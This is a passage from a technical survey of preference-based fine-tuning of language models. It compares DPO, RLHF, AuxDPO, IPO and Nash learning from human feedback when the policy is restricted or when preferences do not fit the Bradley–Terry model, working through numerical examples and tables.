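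Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Responses 1 and 2 are both better than response 3 under the true reward, but no value of θ gives them both a higher implicit reward than response 3.

Suppose almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true reward gap is 1, so fitting the comparisons brings $\beta\theta$ close to 1. With β = 10, θ is then about 0.1. The probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the mean reward falls to 0.968. The comparisons correctly favor response 1 over response 3, but this policy can fit them only by taking probability from the best response.

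Other comparison counts lead to other policies. All the rows below use β = 10 and unlimited data, so only the proportions matter.

| Comparisons | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all 1 against 3 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 in favour of 1 against 3 | 0.040 | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.987 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 1.015 |
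| Almost all 1 against 2 | −0.050 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 1.017 |
| Almost all 2 against 3 | −0.200 | 0.269 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 1.073 |

The slope of the loss at θ = 0 determines the turning point. Each comparison of 1 with 3 pulls θ up with a force of σ(1) − ½ ≈ 0.23. Each comparison of 2 with 3 pulls it down with a force of 0.38, and each comparison of 1 with 2 pulls it down by 0.46. If the last two kinds are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once comparisons of 1 with 3 outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1.

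The policy in the last row has the highest mean reward, but it scores below the reference policy on the RLHF objective because its KL penalty of 0.13 exceeds its 0.07 gain in reward.

In an earlier example by Shi and colleagues, which relied on a symmetric reward, DPO stayed at the reference policy. In this example, DPO produces a policy worse than the reference. A rare response can't be the cause, because the reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third.

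### What RLHF does with the same policy

RLHF fits the reward separately, so the policy's limits don't distort the reward estimate. With unlimited data, a flexible reward model can recover the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 even if only a small share of comparisons involve response 2.

Given the true reward, RLHF cannot lower the mean reward below that of the reference policy, however limited the policy class. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its score on the RLHF objective is its mean reward. The best policy in the class scores at least as high after subtracting its penalty, so its mean reward must be at least as high too. This guarantee depends on the reward being right, and a reward model that could only produce multiples of (1, −1, 0) would make the same mistake as DPO. A later section compares the two methods when both models are limited.

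To find out where RLHF ends up, Gopalan and colleagues take β to be large, so that the policy stays close to the reference. The expected reward is then roughly linear in the parameter change Δ, and the KL divergence is roughly quadratic:

$$J(\Delta) \approx \text{constant} + g^{\top}\Delta - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta, \qquad \Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of expected reward, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes as the parameters change. The solution is a *natural gradient* step, which gains the most reward for a given change in the distribution, rather than for a given change in the parameters as an ordinary gradient step does.

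In the example, the log-probabilities of the three responses change at rates 1, −1 and 0 as θ rises. The gradient is therefore (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, and the Fisher information is (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The step is −1/(2β), or −0.05 at β = 10. Maximising the RLHF objective exactly gives −0.053, so the approximation is good here. The best response gains probability, and the mean reward rises to 1.018.

The natural gradient step is also a projection, a least-squares fit of the reward that weights each response by its probability under the reference policy. DPO instead weights pairs by how often people compared them. The two nearly agree if the pairs are independent draws from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small, because the logistic function is almost linear near zero. The reference policy in the table would generate all pairs equally often, and the row where all pairs are compared equally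 often has a θ of −0.043, close to RLHF's.

But equal counts are not safe in general. If the same policy starts at θ = 2, the reference probabilities are 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. With β = 1 and equal counts, DPO lowers θ and the mean reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. If the pairs are instead drawn from that reference policy, DPO raises θ by 0.43, close to the natural gradient step of 0.44, and the mean reward rises to 0.93. Response 2 is so rare at this starting point that the useful move is to shift probability from response 3 to response 1.

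### AuxDPO: giving the misfit somewhere to go

The natural gradient depends on the reward only through the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses. Two rewards that give the same sum lead RLHF to the same policy. Their difference δ satisfies

$$\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=0,$$

with a further average over prompts where there are several. The set of such differences is the *null space*: changes to the reward that make no difference to what this policy should do.

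In the example, δ belongs to the null space whenever it is equal for responses 1 and 2. The true reward then splits into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = -0.5\,(1,\,-1,\,0) + 1.5\,(1,\,1,\,0).$$

The policy can express the first part, which corresponds to βθ = −0.5, the RLHF answer. The second part lies in the null space. Plain DPO cannot represent this part and distorts θ instead.

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an auxiliary variable for each response in the data. The loss on a pair becomes

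$$-\log\sigma\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training adjusts θ and δ together while holding δ to the null space. Between them they can now match any reward, so every KL term can reach zero and the comparison counts stop mattering. The paper proves that, for large enough β, the resulting θ is within a chosen tolerance of the RLHF solution. The data must still connect the responses. If people compare only 1 with 3, the fit requires only that βθ plus the auxiliary part equal 1, and infinitely many combinations satisfy that.

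### The experiments, and how far the theory reaches

In the three-response problem, Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss, and DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to keep preferred responses likely. With 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each of the other pairs, they report a mean reward of 0.895 for DPO, 0.969 for both IPO and DPO-Positive, and 1.199 for AuxDPO. With ten comparisons of each pair, the mean reward was 1.17 for DPO, 1.03 for IPO and 1.20 for AuxDPO.

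The reported θ values, 0.40 for DPO and −0.50 for AuxDPO, are consistent with β = 1, which is too small for the large-β theory to be accurate. Maximising the RLHF objective exactly at β = 1 gives θ ≈ −1.0 and a mean reward of about 1.42, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half the distance to the optimum. DPO's failure in this example does not require a large β, because its implicit reward gaps are exactly proportional to θ. With β = 0.1 and nearly all comparisons between responses 1 and 3, θ is about 10 and the policy gives response 1 almost every time.

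For neural networks, the paper shows that the error in the linear approximation shrinks like 1/β. It doesn't give the β needed for a particular model, which depends on how sharply the network's log-probabilities curve. DPO runs often use a β of around 0.1.

The language-model tests included Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. One version of the model trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, and another on UltraFeedback. These are the shares of questions that the model's generated answers got right:

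| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO did worse than the starting model in several subjects, including history, where its score fell from 38.1% to 32.5%. AuxDPO scored 47.4% in history. The methods also differed in ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy fell by 8.2% relative to the starting model under DPO and rose by 18.4% under AuxDPO. In further runs that updated only part of each network, AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when the trainable part was very small, as the theory would predict. In the implementation tested, AuxDPO needed far more memory than DPO, about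 82 GiB compared with 29 GiB on most of the graphics processors.

The theorem may not explain these large gains. It requires the auxiliary variables, δ, to make a weighted sum of gradient vectors equal zero. When all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model are trained, each vector has 8 billion entries, but the whole dataset supplies only several hundred thousand vectors. Unless those vectors are linearly dependent, the only solution is δ = 0, which is plain DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore relax the constraint to a penalty on each batch and add a term that keeps δ away from what they call "the trivial solution". The method they tested on large models is thus a DPO loss with a bounded, adjustable offset for each response, and these offsets need not lie in the null space. They also didn't compare AuxDPO with an RLHF model, so the tests can't show whether it came closer to RLHF's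 policy.

### Early stopping and weight decay are restrictions too

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that early stopping, weight decay, dropout and even machine precision restrict a policy, as a small network does. For example, a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate can only produce policies that a limited number of updates can reach. The substitution behind DPO assumes a search over all policies. If RLHF and DPO can search only a set $S$ of policies, they are not guaranteed to pick the same one.

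The proof assumes that each prompt has two equally likely responses and that β = 1. Minimising the DPO loss is then equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, and maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Both divergences are zero at π = π\*, but they penalise other policies differently. The proof does not give a set $S$ on which the two methods have different optimal policies, but one is easy to construct.

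Suppose two prompts occur equally often. On the first, π\* gives one response a probability of 0.9. On the second, it gives both responses a probability of 0.5. If the policy must use the same probability on both prompts, DPO averages the two probabilities, which gives 0.70, while RLHF averages the log-odds, which gives 0.75. The reward is known exactly in this example, and the gap comes entirely from the restriction.

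Hu and colleagues also ran a simulation with three responses, adding the same penalty to the DPO and RLHF objectives as a stand-in for weight decay. Without the penalty, the two methods reached nearly identical policies. As the penalty increased, the policies moved considerably further apart. Some of this divergence may be due to the scale of the losses, since two losses with the same minimum but different curvature respond differently to the same penalty.

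Early stopping matters more in practice than these small examples suggest. With one label per pair, the unrestricted minimum of the DPO loss ignores the reference policy, so the trained policy stays near it partly because of the stopping rule, not only because of β. Hu and colleagues accept that DPO often works well, but argue that its link with RLHF does not by itself explain its success and that researchers should study the loss as people actually train with it. To support this, they derive the same loss from a deliberately unrealistic model with Gaussian noise and no reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proposes losses that don't rely on the substitution.

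### How DPO's defenders can reply

A large model, however, may not be misspecified on the training pairs at all. A model with 8 billion parameters and a few hundred thousand training pairs can probably fit almost any pattern of rewards on the recorded responses. The linear algebra behind AuxDPO supports this. If the gradient vectors of the recorded responses are linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can produce any small set of implicit rewards on them. The auxiliary variables are redundant under the same condition.

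Gopalan (2025) answers this in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the same work. A reward function has to score any response to any prompt, and a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters can't come close to setting all those scores independently. Fitting the recorded pairs also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared, and DPO's loss doesn't directly control those changes. This happened in a real language model in Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiment, where "No" became less likely and "Yes" more likely. A larger model therefore helps most with the responses in the data, but the policy will mostly produce responses that aren't in the data.

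Defenders can also object to the comparison counts. Gopalan and colleagues assume that pairs come from the reference policy, which makes all three responses in their counterexample equally likely, but the counterexample needs one pair to be compared much more often than the others. Unlimited draws from that policy would produce equal counts, and DPO would then improve the mean reward. This is a good objection when developers sample pairs from the model they are about to train. It is weaker for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models. It is also weaker when each prompt has only one or two pairs, because most possible pairs then have a count of zero, which is far from what unlimited sampling would give.

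## What is learned when people's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model?

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided the policy is unrestricted and the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum. That optimum comes from the scores that best predict the comparisons, but some patterns of preference do not fit any set of scores. The resulting failures remain even with an unrestricted policy, unlike those in the previous section, which came from a limited policy.

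### What the comparisons determine by themselves

Pukdee and colleagues start from the records and assume nothing about how they arose. Let $D(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a record has prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. The *conditional preference distribution* is

$$\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{D(x,y,y')}{D(x,y,y')+D(x,y',y)},$$

which is the share of comparisons between the two responses that $y$ wins. It exists for every pair that people compare, whether or not a reward lies behind their choices.

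Suppose each winner in a dataset is drawn from a distribution $p_+$ and each loser, independently, from a distribution $p_-$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that ω then fits the Bradley–Terry model, with reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$. In the South Africa example, let the losers come from the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the winners from the optimal policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Records in which C beats A have probability 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.265, and records in which A beats C have probability 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. So C wins 88% of its comparisons with A, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts when C has reward 2 and A has reward 0.

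Conversely, if ω fits the Bradley–Terry model, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same ω, but the winners and losers in the actual dataset need not be independent. For example, when a person chooses between two samples from one model, the winner and loser usually depend on each other. Developers can also enforce independence by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's and always labeling the strong model's answer the winner. The Bradley–Terry model then holds by construction, whatever people think of the answers, and the reward measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one.

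If no reward fits ω, maximum likelihood finds the projection described earlier. Pukdee and colleagues show that this projection is at the level of preferences, so the model doesn't have to account for why people compared a given pair of responses, as a model of whole records would.

### Why a larger network does not help

Let $f^*(x,y,y')=\log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model these log-odds are differences of rewards, and differences cancel around any three responses. Wills and colleagues measure the failure to cancel with the *curl*,

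$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

The *triangle-curl*, $\mathcal{I}(f^*)$, is the average of the squared curl over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the pairs. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Zero curl is enough because we can pick any response $y_0$ and give every response $y$ the score $f^*(y,y_0)$. When all the curls are zero, the difference between two scores is the log-odds for that pair.

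A network that gives each response one score always has zero curl, because the score differences cancel however the network computes the scores. Fang and colleagues explain the restriction by counting. With $n$ responses, there are $n(n-1)/2$ win probabilities to match but only $n-1$ free score differences. For 100 responses, there are 4,950 probabilities and 99 free differences. More capacity lets the network set those 99 differences more accurately, but it can't increase their number.

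Suppose people compare three responses, seeing each pair equally often. They prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each 70% of the time. By symmetry, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. DPO then leaves the policy at the reference.

In the other case, people prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each 70% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but they still do not fit the model. A 70% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, so the gap between 1 and 3 would have to be 1.69, which implies a win rate of about 84%. The best compromise predicts 64% for the two neighbouring pairs and 76% for 1 against 3. Using another strictly increasing link function instead of the logistic would not remove the conflict, because the gap between 1 and 3 would still be larger than either of the other two.

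In the consistent case, the fitted scores rank every pair correctly, so contextual preference accuracy is as high as it can be. In the cycle, accuracy is 50%, because the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. Scoring the responses in the order 1, 2, 3 would raise it to 57%, since two of the three pairs would be right. The fit also depends on how often each pair is compared. If people never compared 3 with 1, the fitted model would predict that 1 beats 3 about 84% of the time, although the true figure is 30%.

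### How much loss the misfit causes

Wills and colleagues bound the lowest excess logistic risk that any score function in a class $\mathcal{S}$ can reach. Write $\Delta_s$ for the difference between two responses' scores under $s$, and let $s^*(x,y)$ be the average of $f^*(x,y,U)$ over a random opponent $U$. Then

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*)\;\le\;\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Delta_s)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)\;\le\;\frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*).$$

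The score $s^*$ is the closest fit to the log-odds in squared error. The first term on the right is the class's error in approximating that score, and more capacity reduces it. The last term depends only on people's preferences.

Both bounds assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution and that the log-odds have a finite mean square, which rules out unanimous preferences. The lower bound also needs every true and predicted probability to lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.2, the two cases give these values:

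| | Cycle | Consistent order |
|---|---|---|
| Curl | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| Triangle-curl | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Lower bound on excess risk | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Lowest excess risk with scores | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| Upper bound on excess risk | 0.060 | 0.007 |

The upper bound is close in both cases, and the lower bound is about five times too small. Both averages include draws in which the same response appears twice, and these draws contribute nothing.

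Wills and colleagues prove that, for neural networks, the approximation term vanishes as depth and width grow, if $s^*$ is smooth enough. The rate slows sharply as the input dimension grows, so for text the result establishes that a large enough network exists but gives no useful estimate of its size. With finite data, the upper bound has two additional terms, one for the richness of the class and one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

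The triangle-curl cannot be estimated directly from a typical preference dataset. Doing so requires repeated judgments on all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, and many datasets have only one pair per prompt. Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator to future work.

### Pooling people who each fit the model

Pooled choices can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even when each person's choices follow it exactly. Suppose everyone follows the model and ranks three responses in the same order, but half of the people have weak preferences, with reward gaps of 0.5 between neighbouring responses, and the other half have strong preferences, with gaps of 4. In the pooled data, the better response wins 80% of comparisons between neighbours and 87% of comparisons between the best and the worst. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the 80% rate for neighbours would predict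 94% for the best against the worst.

If people disagree about the order, pooling their preferences can produce a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups have rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 of (6, 3, 0), (0, 6, 3) and (3, 0, 6). Two groups prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, and the pooled probability of each preference is 64%. The best-fitting single reward function gives all three responses the same value, so DPO would leave the reference model unchanged even though every group has clear preferences.

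The strength of such a cycle is limited if each person's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Those choices have the same probabilities as choices read off a random ranking, and any ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. The three pooled win rates therefore sum to at most 2, so they cannot all exceed two thirds. The 70% cycle above exceeds this limit, so it could arise only if some individuals' own choices did not fit the Bradley–Terry model under any reward.

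Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how pooling interacts with the features that a reward model uses. Their reward model turns each prompt and response into a feature vector φ and computes the score from that, so responses with identical features get identical scores. Let $\omega_\phi$ be the average win probability over all pairs that look the same through φ. For any reward built on φ, the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

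$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_\phi)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta_r)\big).$$

The *embedding loss*, on the left, is what the features discard. The *agreement cost*, on the right, is the error from representing what remains by one score per response. Dong and colleagues extend the decomposition to DPO and bound the agreement cost from below by a weighted average of squared curls.

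In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next two thirds of the time, and each response has a two-bit feature vector. A model given both bits can distinguish all three responses, so its embedding loss is zero and the cycle appears as agreement cost. A model given only the first bit cannot distinguish response 1 from response 3. Averaging over those two makes every pair look evenly split, which a flat reward fits perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the cycle appears as embedding loss instead.

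The total loss is the same in both versions, 0.057 per pair of different responses. Richer features cannot raise the lowest attainable loss if they include everything in the coarser ones, because any reward built on the coarse features is still available. The paper's claim of a tradeoff, in which richer features can hurt, rests on lower bounds for the two parts of the loss, which move in opposite directions. In experiments on three preference datasets, Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. That minimum must have another cause, such as limited data, imperfect training or the limits they place on the reward.

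### A perfect fit can still serve people badly

The Bradley–Terry model only restricts how win rates among three or more responses relate to each other, so with two responses some reward fits any pooled win rate exactly. Suppose 60% of people value response 1 at 0.2 and response 2 at 0, while the other 40% value response 1 at 0 and response 2 at 1. Each person chooses a response they value at $u$ over one they value at $u'$ with probability $\sigma(s(u-u'))$, where $s=10$ sets how sharply choices follow values. Response 1 then wins 53% of comparisons. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always produces response 1, which has an average value of 0.12, although response 2 has an average value of 0.40.

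*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the worst case of this ratio over all populations whose values lie between 0 and 1. The ratio is the best average value that any allowed policy could give, divided by the average value of the method's learned policy. In the example, it is 3.3. The loss occurs because the logistic function flattens out. Someone with a great deal at stake can choose response 2 at most 100% of the time, which is only slightly more often than people who mildly prefer response 1 choose it.

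Some of this loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about 5 at $s=10$. Different populations can produce identical comparisons, so no method can tell which one it is serving. For RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this setting, the distortion without a KL limit is at least about $s$ and at most of order $s^2$. When the policy must also stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, it can grow exponentially in $s$. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, it has no bound in terms of $s$ at all. These are results about the worst population, and a typical one may lose far less.

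### Identity preference optimisation: the win rate as the target

Azar and colleagues raise a different concern about the log-odds. When choices are unanimous, the fitted reward gap is infinite, so DPO drives the losing response's probability to zero however large β is. They suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because regularisation keeps its reward model from fitting such extreme gaps.

Their remedy replaces the reward with something bounded. Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the distribution that produced the compared responses. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims at

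$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[w(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, so the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{w/\beta}$. The implicit reward gap between two responses should therefore equal the gap between their win rates. IPO estimates this with a squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

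Each record pulls the gap between the two responses' scores towards ½ in favour of its winner. If $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $p$, the average target for the gap is $p-\tfrac12$. With three responses, the average targets for $y$ over $y'$ and $y'$ over $y''$ need not add up to the target for $y$ over $y''$, in which case no scores can match all three. But if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the score differences closest to these targets in squared error are exactly $w(x,y)-w(x,y')$. The part of the targets that no scores can match adds a constant to the loss, so it doesn't change which scores minimise it.

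IPO's guarantee therefore needs no Bradley–Terry assumption. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, the loss has a unique minimum at the stated target, provided that $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. Otherwise, as with a Bradley–Terry fit, the loss does not determine the probability of responses that never appear in a comparison.

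IPO's practical advantage is that β limits how far the policy moves even when preferences are unanimous. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO gives it probability 1 at any β. However, the same β has different effects in the two methods, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, as it does in the South Africa example. With pairs drawn from the reference policy and β = 1, IPO's target there is 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 for A, B and C, while DPO's is 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

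IPO doesn't change which responses gain most. Setting the derivative of the expected Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big]=w(x,y),$$

so the fitted rewards follow the order of the win rates, whether or not the model is correct. Gölz and colleagues identify this order with the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they win. With unlimited data from independent pairs, DPO and IPO raise responses in the same order and differ in how far they raise them. On the 70% cycle, all win rates are 50%, and IPO stays at the reference too.

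An experiment by Azar and colleagues appears to contradict this. Among four responses with partly cyclic preferences, IPO with β = 0.1 favoured response 4, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured response 1, which beats response 2 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. If all pairs were equally common, an exact DPO fit would also have ranked response 4 first, so the difference probably comes from sampling or incomplete training.

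Both methods share a weakness, which is that the response they favour depends on the mix of responses it is compared with in the data. Suppose people prefer response 2 to response 1 60% of the time and to response 3 80% of the time, while they prefer response 1 to response 3 95% of the time. Response 2 is then preferred to each alternative. But if 80% of the responses in the data are copies of response 3, with 10% for each of the others, response 1 has a win rate of 85% and response 2 only 75%. Both methods then favour response 1 because it is better at beating a weak response that the trained policy should rarely produce. If all three were equally common, response 2 would have the higher win rate, 63% to 62%.

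### Nash equilibrium: a target with no fixed opponent

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the fixed opponent with the strongest possible one:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that people prefer a response from π to a response from π′. A solution is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game between two policies, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the last example, the solution always produces response 2, whatever the data contain. In the 70% cycle, the solution gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose the reference policy in that cycle has probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and people compare all pairs equally often. DPO and IPO then leave the reference policy unchanged, although response 3 beats it 64% of the time.

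Finding the equilibrium requires an estimate of ω itself. Munos and colleagues use a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will choose. This model can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and enough capacity, its predictions do not depend on how often each pair appeared in the data, unlike the scores of a misspecified reward model.

They also argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better. In their example, three types of people produce a cycle in which two thirds of people prefer each response to the next. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, by 0.03 for example, the equilibrium shifts to about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Maximising the Bradley–Terry reward gives all the probability to one response, and the choice jumps to another if that type is slightly more common instead. But the jump occurs because the comparison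 leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the RLHF policy would also change gradually. Gölz and colleagues offer stronger support by proving that the Nash target achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about $s/2$, however the pairs are sampled and however tight the KL limit. The Nash target can still do badly, as in the example with two responses, where it also picks response 1.

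Adding the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy to both sides of the game makes the equilibrium unique. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it in repeated updates. Each update forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, works out every response's win rate against that mixture, and multiplies the mixture's probabilities by a factor that grows with the win rate. After $T$ updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most

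$$\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

At β = 0.1, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates. The result applies to the final policy. Many older algorithms guarantee only that an average of all past policies converges, and storing many language models to average them would take a lot of storage. In a text-summarisation test judged by PaLM 2, a version of Nash-MD won about 60% of comparisons with an RLHF model. Munos and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison because the two methods relied on different learned models.

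Later methods approach the equilibrium faster. This work measures the distance from equilibrium by the *duality gap*, which here is twice the best opponent's margin above 50%. For the policy that response 3 beats 64% of the time, the gap is 0.28. According to *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), magnetic preference optimisation (2024) needs about 100 times as many updates to make the gap ten times smaller. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reduces this to about ten times as many, and each update needs only one gradient step.

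Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate for optimistic multiplicative weights, an older algorithm for such games. After an initial phase, each tenfold reduction in error takes the same number of updates. The algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the original game, whereas methods that add a KL penalty converge to a somewhat different policy.

The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible response a positive probability. The 70% cycle satisfies this, but the consistent order does not, since its only equilibrium always produces the best response. The assumption also fails for language models, because their possible outputs include gibberish that loses to every sensible answer and that no equilibrium would produce. Even where the assumption holds, the guaranteed speed is proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With a thousand responses,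 that cube is at most one in a billion. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that a broad class of algorithms, including this one, can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two actions.

All of these rates are measured in updates, not human comparisons. Munos and colleagues' analysis assumes that the preference model is known. If ω has to be estimated, errors in the estimate carry over into the game, and an algorithm can converge quickly to the equilibrium of the wrong preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Ye and colleagues also analysed learning from a fixed dataset, assuming that the preference model belongs to a finite set of candidates.

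## What can be guaranteed if the target is a distribution of responses instead of a reward?

Suppose an ideal language model exists, and people choose between two responses according to how often that model would give each one. Some methods then provably converge to the ideal model as comparisons accumulate, but RLHF and DPO in general do not. The value of this guarantee depends on whether anyone would want the ideal model, which is doubtful for questions with a correct answer.

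### An ideal model behind the choices

Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, which they first presented in 2025 and later revised, treat comparisons as indirect evidence about a distribution. Write $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ for the language model that people would ideally like to have. The assumption is that people choose in proportion to its probabilities raised to a power γ > 0:

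$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y_1\mid x)^{\gamma}}{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y_1\mid x)^{\gamma}+\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y_2\mid x)^{\gamma}}.$$

If the ideal model gives one response with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2, then with γ = 0.5 people choose between them in proportion to the square roots of those probabilities, 0.707 and 0.447. They choose the first response about 61% of the time. They would choose it about 71% of the time with γ = 1 and about 86% with γ = 2.

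As a description of choices, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ideal}}$, so it can't describe cycles or divided populations, as in the previous section. Conversely, any Bradley–Terry reward $r$ corresponds to an ideal model proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$, whatever γ is, so comparisons can't determine γ. In the South Africa example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 fit an ideal model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51 if γ = 2; 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 if γ = 1; and 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 if γ = 0.5. The developer has to pick γ, much as the developer of an RLHF model picks β.

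What the framework changes is the target, which, unlike π\*, does not depend on the reference policy.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had already worked out the case γ = 1. They prove that ordinary reward modelling then recovers the logarithm of the annotator's ideal distribution, up to a constant. They also show that what DPO recovers depends on how annotators are assumed to choose. If annotators choose in proportion to their ideal probabilities, DPO converges to the reference policy times the ideal distribution raised to the power 1/β. If they instead judge how far each response improves on the reference policy, as DPO's own formula describes, DPO recovers the ideal distribution exactly. The two assumptions can produce identical comparisons, so preference data alone cannot determine which is right.

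### RLHF's dilemma and preference collapse

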